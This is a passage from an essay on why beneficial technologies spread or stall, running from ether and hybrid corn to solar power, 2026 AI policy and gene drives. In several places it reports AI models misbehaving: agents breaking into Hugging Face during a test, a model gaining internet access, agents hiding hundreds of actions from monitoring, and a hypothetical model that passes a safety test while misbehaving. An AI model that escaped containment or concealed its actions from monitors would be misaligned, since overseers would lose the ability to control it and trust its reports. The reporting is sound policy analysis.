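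The safer hypodermic needle may be the most encouraging precedent for biosecurity. Needles that retract or cover themselves after use were on sale in the United States by the late 1980s, and they protected nurses from catching HIV and hepatitis through accidental jabs. Hospitals were slow to buy them because they cost more than ordinary needles. Nurses' unions campaigned for a law, and California passed one in 1998. Congress then passed an act in November 2000 requiring hospitals to use safer devices and consult the staff who handled them. In 2001 injuries from needles and other sharp instruments fell by about 38 per cent in the hospitals researchers were tracking.

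## Do much better technologies spread by themselves?

Nurses had to campaign for safer needles, but surgeons adopted ether without any law requiring it. On 16 October 1846, a Boston dentist, William Morton, showed that a patient who breathed ether could have a tumour cut out without screaming or struggling. By the following June, surgeons in most regions of the world were using it. Cases like this are the best reason to doubt the adoption argument. If a technology is good enough, people may want it without anyone persuading them, and a science-only AI would only have to design technologies that good.

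### Ether and carbolic acid

*Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) compares ether with antisepsis, which spread much more slowly. In 1867 Joseph Lister reported that treating wounds, hands and instruments with carbolic acid prevented infection, which killed up to half of patients after major operations. Two decades later, surgeons at the hospital where Morton had demonstrated ether still operated in coats stiff with old blood. Lister's recommendations took a generation to become routine.

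Gawande attributes the difference to what people could see and who benefited. Pain is visible and immediate, while germs are invisible and an infection appears well after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's work easier because the patient lay still, whereas carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. Money doesn't explain the difference, since a lower death rate should have attracted patients just as painless surgery did. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, because ether was also hard to administer.

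Ether met more resistance than this suggests. *Discussion on Anæsthesia* records a debate among Philadelphia doctors in 1852, when the Pennsylvania Hospital had never allowed anaesthetics. One doctor argued that a single death in 9,000 operations at a London hospital outweighed all the pain relieved in the others. Another had just visited Edinburgh, where a patient told him the city's women would have chloroform, a newer anaesthetic, whether or not their doctors gave it to them. American surgeons also used anaesthetics selectively. According to NYU's *A Calculus of Suffering*, they thought women, white people and the rich felt more pain than men, Black people and the poor, and hospital records show these beliefs affected treatment.

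Lister's antiseptic surgery took between about ten years and a generation to spread, depending on the country and on how strictly one defines antisepsis. Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, argues that Lister's critics had good reasons for doubt, and that many surgeons adopted some of his methods and ignored others. According to Cross, in *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol*, by 1875 surgeons in Germany were enthusiastic and those in France lukewarm, while few English surgeons followed the method thoroughly. In 1882 Andrews reported in *The Present State of Opinion on Antiseptic Surgery in the United States* that most American surgeons accepted the main principles but not all of Lister's procedures.

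Lister's evidence was also weaker than it looks today. Before he used carbolic acid, 16 of his 35 amputation patients died, and afterwards 6 of 40 did. But *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system* explains that death rates at his hospital had always risen and fallen with epidemics, and that he gave no figures for 1865, when the hospital as a whole had done unusually well. Other surgeons reported similar results from cleanliness alone, which was cheaper and quicker.

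Even if carbolic acid worked as well as Lister's figures suggest, a surgeon who performed five amputations with it and five without would have had almost a one in four chance of seeing no improvement. A surgeon could usually see that ether worked after one operation.

Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas spread, listed five attributes in 1962 that affect how quickly people adopt an innovation. They fit these two cases well:

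| Attribute | Meaning | Ether | Lister's antisepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than the old way | Obvious to patient and surgeon | Disputed, and unpleasant for the surgeon |
| Compatibility | How well it fits existing beliefs and habits | Surgeons could operate much as before | Surgeons had to act as if germs were everywhere |
| Complexity | How hard it is to understand and use | Dosing was difficult | Many steps, all of which mattered |
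| Trialability | Whether people can try it on a small scale | One patient was enough | A fair trial needed a new routine and many patients |
| Observability | Whether people can see the results | Within minutes | Only by comparing death rates |

Rogers's list explains successes better than it predicts them, because he gave the attributes no fixed weights. Ether, for example, spread despite its complexity.

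*Ether in the developing world* dates the first preparation of ether to 1540, and American students were inhaling it for fun in the early 1800s. Its use in surgery did not become widely known until 1846, but surgeons then adopted it within months. A science-only AI might have found that use much sooner, and in this case adoption would have followed quickly.

### Hybrid corn

Farmers are a better test than surgeons because they can measure the benefit of a new seed in money. Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary corn. American farmers planted it on about 0.1 per cent of their corn land in 1933 and 96 per cent in 1960.

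Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the adoption of hybrid corn in each state and in smaller farming districts (*Hybrid Corn*, 1957). In a summary of the work, he argued that profit explained much of the variation in when the curves started, how steeply they rose and where they leveled off (*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, 1960).

Hybrid corn yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more almost everywhere. A 15 per cent gain added 7.5 bushels an acre on land that produced 50, but only 3 on land that produced 20. Farmers switched fastest where the gain per farm was largest. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent, because hybrid seed didn't pay on the poorer land.

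Southern farmers started planting hybrid corn late because breeders had to develop a suitable hybrid for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the regions where they could sell the most seed, and public research stations did much of the early breeding elsewhere. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama didn't reach that share until after 1948.

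Profit may not have been enough to start the spread of hybrid corn. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, agrees that hybrids nearly always produced more in field trials but denies that they were clearly worth buying in 1936. Farmers had to buy new seed every year instead of saving their own. Sutch credits the early sales to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it, and to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one hybrid variety survived conspicuously well. In his account, improvements in later hybrids kept adoption going.

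The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities in 1941, by which time all but two had adopted hybrid corn. The farmers had most often first heard of it from salesmen, but they most often named neighbours as the main influence on their decision to adopt it. They also tested it first, on only a small part of their land.

Griliches replied that personality and social standing help explain which farmer goes first, while profit explains why one region moves faster than another. He admitted the two are hard to separate, since poor land and poor people usually go together in the United States. Skinner and Staiger, in *Technology Adoption*, revisited the dispute by comparing how soon different states adopted hybrid corn, tractors, computers and heart-attack treatments. Some states were early with corn, tractors and effective heart treatments alike. These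 states did not tend to have higher incomes, but they did tend to have better-educated people and stronger community ties, which a corn breeder can do little to change.

### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass put independent buyers and imitators into one equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the share who have not yet done so. The left side is the rate at which F grows. The constant p measures how readily people adopt without influence from earlier users, perhaps because of an advertisement or their own judgement. The constant q measures how strongly earlier users influence the rest. At launch F is zero, so only p matters. Imitation then speeds up adoption until too few people are left to sustain the pace.

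Averages from a 1990 review of studies using such models are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. With these values, 3 per cent of eventual adopters join per year at the start. The rate peaks after:

ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.7) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

By then about 46 per cent have adopted, and another 11 per cent are joining per year. Changing the constants gives:

| p | q | Years to peak | Years to 90% |
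|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.06 | 0.38 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.4 |

A better product can raise both constants, because more people buy it on its merits and each user can show neighbours a larger benefit. Doubling both constants halves all the times in the first row. A better product can also increase how many people eventually adopt it, as better hybrids did on marginal land.

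But the equation measures time from when people can get the product, so it leaves out testing, approval and most of scale-up. F also counts only those who will eventually adopt, so the model can reach 100 per cent without a café whose owner would lose money on clean air. The last adopters are also slow. In the first row, reaching 99 per cent takes almost 18 years, which is a serious problem for DNA screening because it needs every seller to take part.

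The basic Bass model also treats each technology separately. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, propose a simplified model in which the potential market for one technology grows as related ones develop. Solar power, for example, is worth more when batteries are cheap.

### Solar panels

Solar power is probably the strongest modern case for the view that a good enough product spreads by itself. After inflation, the price of a panel fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, or by roughly 20 per cent each time the total capacity ever installed doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89 per cent. Approximate figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe show how installations grew:

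| Year | New solar capacity worldwide, in gigawatts |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.3 |
| 2010 | 17 |
| 2015 | 50 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2024 | 600 |

Early buyers used solar cells on satellites and remote equipment, where other sources of power were even less practical. These markets were too small to make panels cheap enough for ordinary homes, and governments paid for much of the next step.

In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, when households paid about 14 cents for electricity. Other electricity customers paid the difference through their bills. Germans who trusted the law to last had a reason to buy panels even if they doubted that solar power was already a good technology. In 2010 Germany installed over 7 of the 17 gigawatts of solar power added worldwide.

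Chinese manufacturers, helped by cheap loans and local governments, built enormous factories to supply Germany and other subsidised markets. China then introduced its own national guaranteed price in 2011, and by the early 2020s it had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every main stage of panel manufacturing. Members of the German parliament had to win a vote before any of this could happen, and a science-only AI could not have won it for them. But if such an AI had designed a panel that cost $0.38 per watt in 2000, they might not have needed such a generous subsidy.

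Once solar panels were cheap, people in some countries needed little persuasion to buy them. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, after the price of grid electricity rose steeply. Families and factories could buy a few panels at a time and see the effect on their next electricity bill.

Large solar farms depend on more people. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable projects were waiting for a grid connection. In the United States, a typical project completed in 2023 started operating about five years after its connection request, compared with less than two years in the early 2000s. Cheaper panels do little to shorten this wait, because new power lines need permits, money and the consent of people whose land they cross.

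Policy affects adoption even in the largest solar market. China changed its pricing rules for new solar projects from June 2025, and developers rushed to finish before the deadline. They installed about 93 gigawatts in May and 14 in June, although the panels were the same in both months.

### Drugs that people ask for

Drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1, such as Wegovy, reduce appetite. In the main trial of Wegovy, people lost about 15 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2 per cent on placebo. After Wegovy was approved in 2021, demand was so strong that the United States had a shortage from 2022 to early 2025. In a November 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, about 18 per cent of American adults said they had taken a GLP-1 drug, for weight loss or another condition.

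The makers of weight-loss drugs advertised heavily, but it also helped that users' friends could see them losing weight. Tablets for high blood pressure lack this advantage, and most people whose blood pressure is uncontrolled feel no symptoms that a tablet would relieve. The tablets have existed for decades and can cost a few cents a day, yet the World Health Organization estimates that only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control.

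Strong demand sped up Wegovy's uptake, but the drug still had to go through years of trials. The first drug of its type had already reached American patients in 2005.

### Benefits that stay invisible

Users of ether, hybrid corn, rooftop panels and Wegovy get the benefit themselves, notice it fairly soon and can try the technology without waiting for others. Infection control, clean air and DNA screening mostly prevent harm, so their benefit is harder to notice, and much of it goes to others. They usually need an organisation to support them, such as a hospital that enforces handwashing or a government that requires screening.

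Making such a measure cheaper may not be enough to spread it. Gawande visited a hospital in northern India where a nurse had wrapped a newborn separately from his mother in a freezing room. Holding a baby against the mother's skin costs nothing and cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. The nurse had learned this and offered it, but the mother said she was too cold. Engineers had also designed an award-winning incubator for poor hospitals out of old car parts, but one of their advisers complained that it was "in more museums than delivery rooms".

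Gawande, quoting Rogers, argued that new practices spread through "people talking to people", so he and his colleagues sent coaches to help birth attendants change their routines. In results published in 2017, attendants carried out 73 per cent of the recommended practices two months into the coaching, compared with 42 per cent at other hospitals. But deaths and serious complications were almost equally common in both groups, perhaps because the hospitals still lacked skills and equipment for emergencies.

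### Bundling protection with something people want

Most technologies that reduce large risks resemble Lister's antisepsis, since the person who pays for them rarely sees the disaster they prevent. But designers can sometimes combine the protection with a benefit people notice. Many people brush their teeth because they like a fresh mouth, and the fluoride in the toothpaste also protects them from decay. Programmers who switch to Rust get shorter code reviews along with fewer security flaws.

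Encryption spread on the web partly because browser makers supported HTTP/2, a faster way of loading pages, only on encrypted connections. Website owners who wanted the speed had to adopt encryption too. Free certificates removed most of the cost, and from 2018 Google's Chrome marked unencrypted pages as "Not secure". The encrypted share of pages that Chrome users visited rose from less than half in 2015 to more than 95 per cent by about 2020. Browser makers could push websites to encrypt because almost everyone used one of a few browsers.

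A bundle is harder to sell when a competitor can offer the attractive part alone. The café owner from the earlier example would pay $2,000 a year for lamps and ventilation and get only $1,000 in benefit. Suppose a manufacturer builds them into an air conditioner that is worth $2,000 a year to the owner and costs $700 a year. The combined machine costs $2,700 and is worth $3,000, so the owner gains $300 by buying it, but would gain $1,300 from a plain air conditioner. The bundle will sell only if the protection is very cheap, if it comes from the same feature as the private benefit, or if someone keeps the plain version off the market.

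A science-only AI could look for designs in which the same feature provides both benefits. Its operators could give it the goal of making products cheaper, faster or less painful, so it wouldn't need a detailed model of people to know that buyers want these things. But unless somebody told it, it would be worse at noticing that a mother refuses skin-to-skin care because the room is cold.

Some AI safety work has already spread through bundling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, and researchers developed it partly to make AI do what its users intend. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that lacked the training. Other companies soon adopted the method because it improved their products. But it rewards a model for winning human approval,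 the skill that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out of models. Safety measures like delaying a release for more testing are harder to bundle, because the developer bears most of the burden and much of the benefit goes to people who may never use the product.

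## Can a demonstration replace persuasion?

Some safety measures will never be part of a product people want, so governments have to require them. Officials usually need convincing first. A working device or a checkable result might convince them with little argument, and a science-only AI could supply one even if it doesn't understand people. For example, it could show that a standard safety test is unreliable by training a small model that passes the test and still misbehaves.

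Such results suit an AI that nobody fully trusts, because the audience can check them. Suppose officials think a claimed danger has probability p of being real, and that a real danger would always produce the evidence they are shown. Afterwards they should believe in it with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p) × e)

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, and the evidence would certainly look convincing if it were. Let e be the chance that the evidence would look just as convincing if the danger weren't real. If a company with something to gain merely asserts the danger, e might be 50 per cent, and the reader's belief rises to 33 per cent. If independent engineers can repeat the experiment and e drops to 1 per cent, belief rises to 96 per cent. An AI that models humans could raise e again, as it could with Kumar and Garrabrant's transit designs.

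Officials who believe a danger is real still have to decide what to do about it. In 1945, scientists who agreed about the danger of the atomic bomb disagreed about how to respond to it.

### The proposal to demonstrate the atomic bomb

In June 1945, seven scientists from the bomb project's Chicago laboratory asked the US government to show the weapon to the world before using it on a city. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) were mainly concerned with the years after the war. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because other countries understood the physics. They thought every country had reason to fear nuclear war, so only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement to prevent it. A surprise attack on Japan would deepen that mistrust, because nobody would believe that a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used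 it without warning wanted to abolish it. They suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, so that America could say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

They also warned that the demonstration would start an arms race at once if no agreement followed. If they could not expect an agreement, they preferred to keep the bomb hidden for longer, so that other countries would join the race late and without knowing for certain that a bomb could work.

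James Franck, who chaired the committee, took the report to Washington. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide to the Secretary of War lied to him, and he never got to present it in person. Four days later the government's scientific panel, whose members included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave its own advice. In *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They did want the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June and recommended an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

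The Chicago scientists wanted to win the trust of the Soviet Union and other countries, while the panel wanted Japan to surrender. The panel was probably right about Japan. On 9 August, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and a Soviet declaration of war, Japan's six most senior leaders were still evenly split over the terms of surrender, so the emperor had to decide. Some Japanese officers had argued that the Americans couldn't have many more bombs, and they could have dismissed an explosion on an empty island more easily.

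Nobody can know whether a demonstration of the atomic bomb would have won Soviet trust. But by 1946 every government knew what the bomb had done to two cities, and they still couldn't agree on how to control it. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) set out an American plan for an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. The United States would share its secrets in stages, starting with what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work. Under the version it presented to the United Nations that June, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

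In July 1946 the Americans held a demonstration much like the one Franck and colleagues had described, though only after using the bomb in war. Foreign observers, including Soviet ones, watched two explosions at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The first explosion sank only five of the target ships, and many observers were disappointed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Its spies had reported on the American project throughout the war, so an early demonstration would have revealed less to Stalin than the Chicago scientists feared.

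### Measuring the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments and companies argued about this for a decade. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations was about a third lower than in the 1960s. NASA soon confirmed the loss from satellite data and found that it covered an area the size of Antarctica. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which was to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

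Governments were already working toward a treaty before the ozone hole measurements appeared, so this is a less clear case of a successful demonstration than it looks. They had signed a framework agreement in March 1985, two months before the measurements were published, and had planned to negotiate limits by 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty was not based on the ozone hole, because scientists had not yet explained it. Two weeks after the treaty was signed, researchers announced the aircraft measurements that linked the hole to CFCs. The hole probably made the public more worried and the negotiators bolder, though nobody can say how much weaker the treaty would have been without it.

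Substitutes for CFCs mattered too, but they weren't ready when the treaty was signed. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had found promising substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped work on them around 1980, because they would cost more and customers had no reason to switch. In 1986 it said it would support international limits, and that substitutes could be available in about five years if there was a market for them, which the treaty then created.

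New evidence had its clearest effect later, in March 1988. On 4 March, DuPont's chief executive told three US senators that science did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March, a panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. By 24 March, DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs. Once substitutes were coming, governments could tighten the treaty cheaply, and they moved the end of CFC production in rich countries to 1996.

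A science-only AI could have supplied the measurements, the chemistry and the substitutes much sooner. It would have been less useful in the talks, which lasted until 1990, about how much rich countries should pay to help poorer ones switch. Even in this unusually successful case, rich countries took more than ten years after the Antarctic measurements to stop producing CFCs. Some heads of AI laboratories expect to build artificial general intelligence in much less time.

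### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Amateurs around the world could pick up its radio signal, so nobody had to take Moscow's word for it. A rocket that could put an 84 kg satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to America.

President Eisenhower was fairly calm about Sputnik, partly because secret flights over the Soviet Union had given him a better idea of its strength. His critics used the satellite as evidence of a "missile gap" and demanded many more American missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States went on to build about a thousand of one type of missile alone. In 1967, ten years after Sputnik, the two countries agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

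A simple calculation shows why a demonstration can lead to restraint in one case and a race in another. Suppose restraint is worth 10 to a country if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 4 either way. The country should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. A demonstration that makes the technology look more valuable might raise the value of racing to 7, which raises that threshold to 70 per cent. If the demonstration also makes the danger clearer, so that mutual restraint becomes worth 20, the threshold falls to 35 per cent.

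Countries had little to gain from racing each other on CFCs but a lot to gain from racing on missiles, and advanced AI is closer to missiles in this respect. A demonstration that an AI can break into almost any computer shows a government that the AI is dangerous, but also that it could be used as a weapon.

### What governments and companies did about AI in 2026

Two events in 2026 showed governments what AI could do: Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test in July. The main American responses, including those that involved China, were:

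| Date in 2026 | Response | Status or result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on government testing of powerful models before release | Voluntary |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order AI systems to slow down or shut down | In committee |
| September | Senators of both parties question OpenAI about the break-in | Inquiries only |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Over after 11 days |
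| Late September | The US and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Details still open |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 10 November | American AI Security Act, which would require government review before release | In committee |
| 19 November | 26 House members launch an AI safety caucus | No powers of its own |

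The July break-in clearly prompted some of this. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the founders of the caucus named the break-in as a reason for starting the group.

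Other responses had begun earlier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require audits and incident reports, grew out of a House draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in early June. The United States and China had resumed official talks on AI in May. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people who told Semafor that a group of senators negotiating a safety bill in September were responding largely to an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The researcher had quit with a public warning, which is an ordinary form of persuasion.

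The White House preferred voluntary measures both before and after these events. In February it called a Utah AI safety bill "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts, and the bill died in the state Senate. The June order came two months after the Mythos Preview announcement, so the model may have influenced it. But the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In the September accord, companies promised internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee to follow up on problems. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that none of this is legally enforceable. President Trump signed an executive order the same day, but it mainly tells officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial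 intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

OpenAI paused training in September because another of its models had gained limited access to the internet. The company treated the incident as a fault to fix. It set teams of agents to break out of its test environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not checked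 the repairs.

Talks with China have continued, but on a modest scale. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what will count as an "incident" and who will answer the hotline. It also quotes a Brookings Institution researcher who thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely soon. When Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

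The November elections may change more than either event did. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than runaway agents. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December. That was less than eight months after the Mythos Preview announcement, whereas the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the Antarctic measurements, so it is too early to conclude that the demonstrations failed.

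### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), to find out why officials take up some ideas and ignore others. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. A crisis can draw attention to a problem for a while, but specialists need years to work out a proposal, and elections and public moods change on their own schedule. A law becomes likely when all three line up, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so someone, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, has to have a proposal ready and push it through.

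Even after Sputnik, supporters of federal money for American schools and colleges had to persuade Congress that the satellite was a reason to provide it. They had been losing in Congress for years before the launch. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott then presented student loans and science teaching as a matter of defence, and the National Defense Education Act became law within a year of the launch.

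In 2026, people used the July break-in to argue for many different policies. Members of Congress have proposed shutdown powers, compulsory audits, liability for companies whose agents hack someone, and a ban on superintelligence, and companies have made their own proposals. Anthropic published a framework in June and had turned it into a draft bill by early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would require safety tests and outside evaluators, but it would also override some state laws. The government could stop a model only by convincing a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These limits may be sensible, but Anthropic helped choose them and would have to obey the law.

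Even a quick response can fail to cover the problem it was meant to address. As introduced, the Kill Switch bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The July break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

A science-only AI could help its operators prepare for a window for legislation. It could test whether a shutdown switch stops a large group of agents, or design a way to check that a data centre is complying with a limit on training, so that lawmakers have something workable to require. But it couldn't help Lieu find the compromise that would win over a committee chair. By mid-September, Congress had almost no chance of acting before the elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Lieu now hopes to pass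 his bill before the new Congress meets in January.

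## Can a few actors deploy a fix for everyone?

Lieu needs majorities in both houses of Congress to pass his bill, but a company that controls a popular browser can change how millions of computers behave without a vote. The browser change is an example of unilateral deployment, in which one actor or a small group applies a fix that affects everyone, without each person choosing it. Broad adoption requires many people or organisations to each start using the fix.

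Fluoride can be delivered through toothpaste or through the public water supply. If 60 per cent of households choose fluoride toothpaste, it protects 60 per cent of them. A water company that adds fluoride at its treatment plant reaches every household it supplies, including those that would never have bought the toothpaste. This seems to avoid the adoption gap, because one decision replaces the whole uptake stage. One decision can also remove fluoride from every household's water at once, as happened when Utah and Florida banned it in public water in 2025.

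### Free certificates

Faster page loading gave website owners a reason to adopt encryption, but they also needed a certificate. This is a file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular site. Most owners had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. In December 2015 a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically to anyone. A program on the owner's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the site by posting a file there, and installs the result. By early 2020 Let's Encrypt served almost 200 million websites with 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $3.35 million.

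Such a small team could do this because every browser relies on a short list of trusted certificate issuers. Getting onto the list takes years, and old devices may never receive the updated list. Let's Encrypt avoided the wait by persuading IdenTrust, an established issuer, to vouch for it. Let's Encrypt also needed browser makers to accept it and hosting companies to turn on encryption for customers who had never thought about encryption.

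Resistance was mild. In 2018 the web designer Eric Meyer pointed out that encryption had made the web slower for schools in rural Uganda, which share a satellite link and can no longer keep local copies of popular pages. A more serious conflict came in 2019, when Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate. Most people outside the Kazakh government probably approved, even though three American companies had overruled a state inside its own borders.

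### The FBI's warrant

In early 2021 hackers used then-unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that organisations run to handle their email, to install web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a piece of code that lets an outsider control a server over the internet. Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March and released patches. Many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained in the United States at the end of the month.

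In April the FBI itself deleted some of the web shells. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), agents copied each web shell and then used it to send the server a command to delete that one file. The attackers' back door gave the FBI access to every server it needed. The FBI removed only the web shells of one early group, which were hard for owners to find because each file had a different name.

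A magistrate in Houston authorised the operation (The Washington Times, 2021). One judge was enough because a 2016 change to federal court rules allows a single warrant to cover hacked computers in many districts. The FBI did not ask or tell the owners beforehand, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*. It tried to email them afterwards, going through their internet providers if it could not find an address.

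The FBI (2021) told companies that it had not patched the flaws or looked for any other malicious software. A hacker could break into the same server again until its owner installed Microsoft's patch. Deleting a known file is much less likely to break a server than updating its email system, which may be why a judge would allow it. Some lawyers worried about the precedent, but in January 2025 the FBI announced that it had used the method again to remove another malicious program from about 4,200 American computers.

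### Gene drives

A gene drive could spread a change through a whole species after a small release. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of them inherit it. If copying never fails and mating is random, an ordinary copy survives only in offspring that received ordinary copies from both parents, which means that the share of ordinary copies squares every generation:

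share without the drive after n generations = (1 − q)^(2^n)

Here q is the share of copies that have the drive at the start. If q is 1 per cent, 28 per cent of copies lack the drive after seven generations, and fewer than 1 per cent lack it after nine. Nine mosquito generations take well under a year. A drive that harms its carriers spreads more slowly.

In 2018 a team at Imperial College London tested a gene drive in caged malaria mosquitoes. Females with two copies can't bite or lay eggs, and the caged populations died out within 7 to 11 generations. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young African children. If the drive worked in the wild, it could prevent many such deaths without anyone needing to take a medicine or hang up a net.

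Yet by the end of 2025 nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria, the research group that grew out of the Imperial work, started with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive. In 2019 it released sterile males in a village in Burkina Faso, after meeting with residents for years and obtaining a permit from the national biosafety agency. It released a second strain, also without a drive, in August 2025. The military government suspended the project within days, then ordered the mosquitoes destroyed. Local campaigners had argued that the technology was unpredictable and that foreigners were experimenting on Africans.

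An unscrupulous scientist with a good laboratory could release gene-drive mosquitoes without permission. Most people who can build gene drives want permission, partly because mosquitoes cross borders and an unapproved release in one country could turn its neighbours against gene drives altogether. They also want it because they need to return to the villages for years to count mosquitoes and malaria cases.

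### Cooling the planet

Aircraft could cool the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $3.5 billion to prepare and then an average of $2.25 billion a year for its first 15 years. They assumed that new high-altitude planes would make about 4,000 flights in the first year and 60,000 in the fifteenth. Smith later put the cost of one degree of cooling at roughly $18 billion a year. Dozens of governments could afford that, and a few individuals could pay for the early years.

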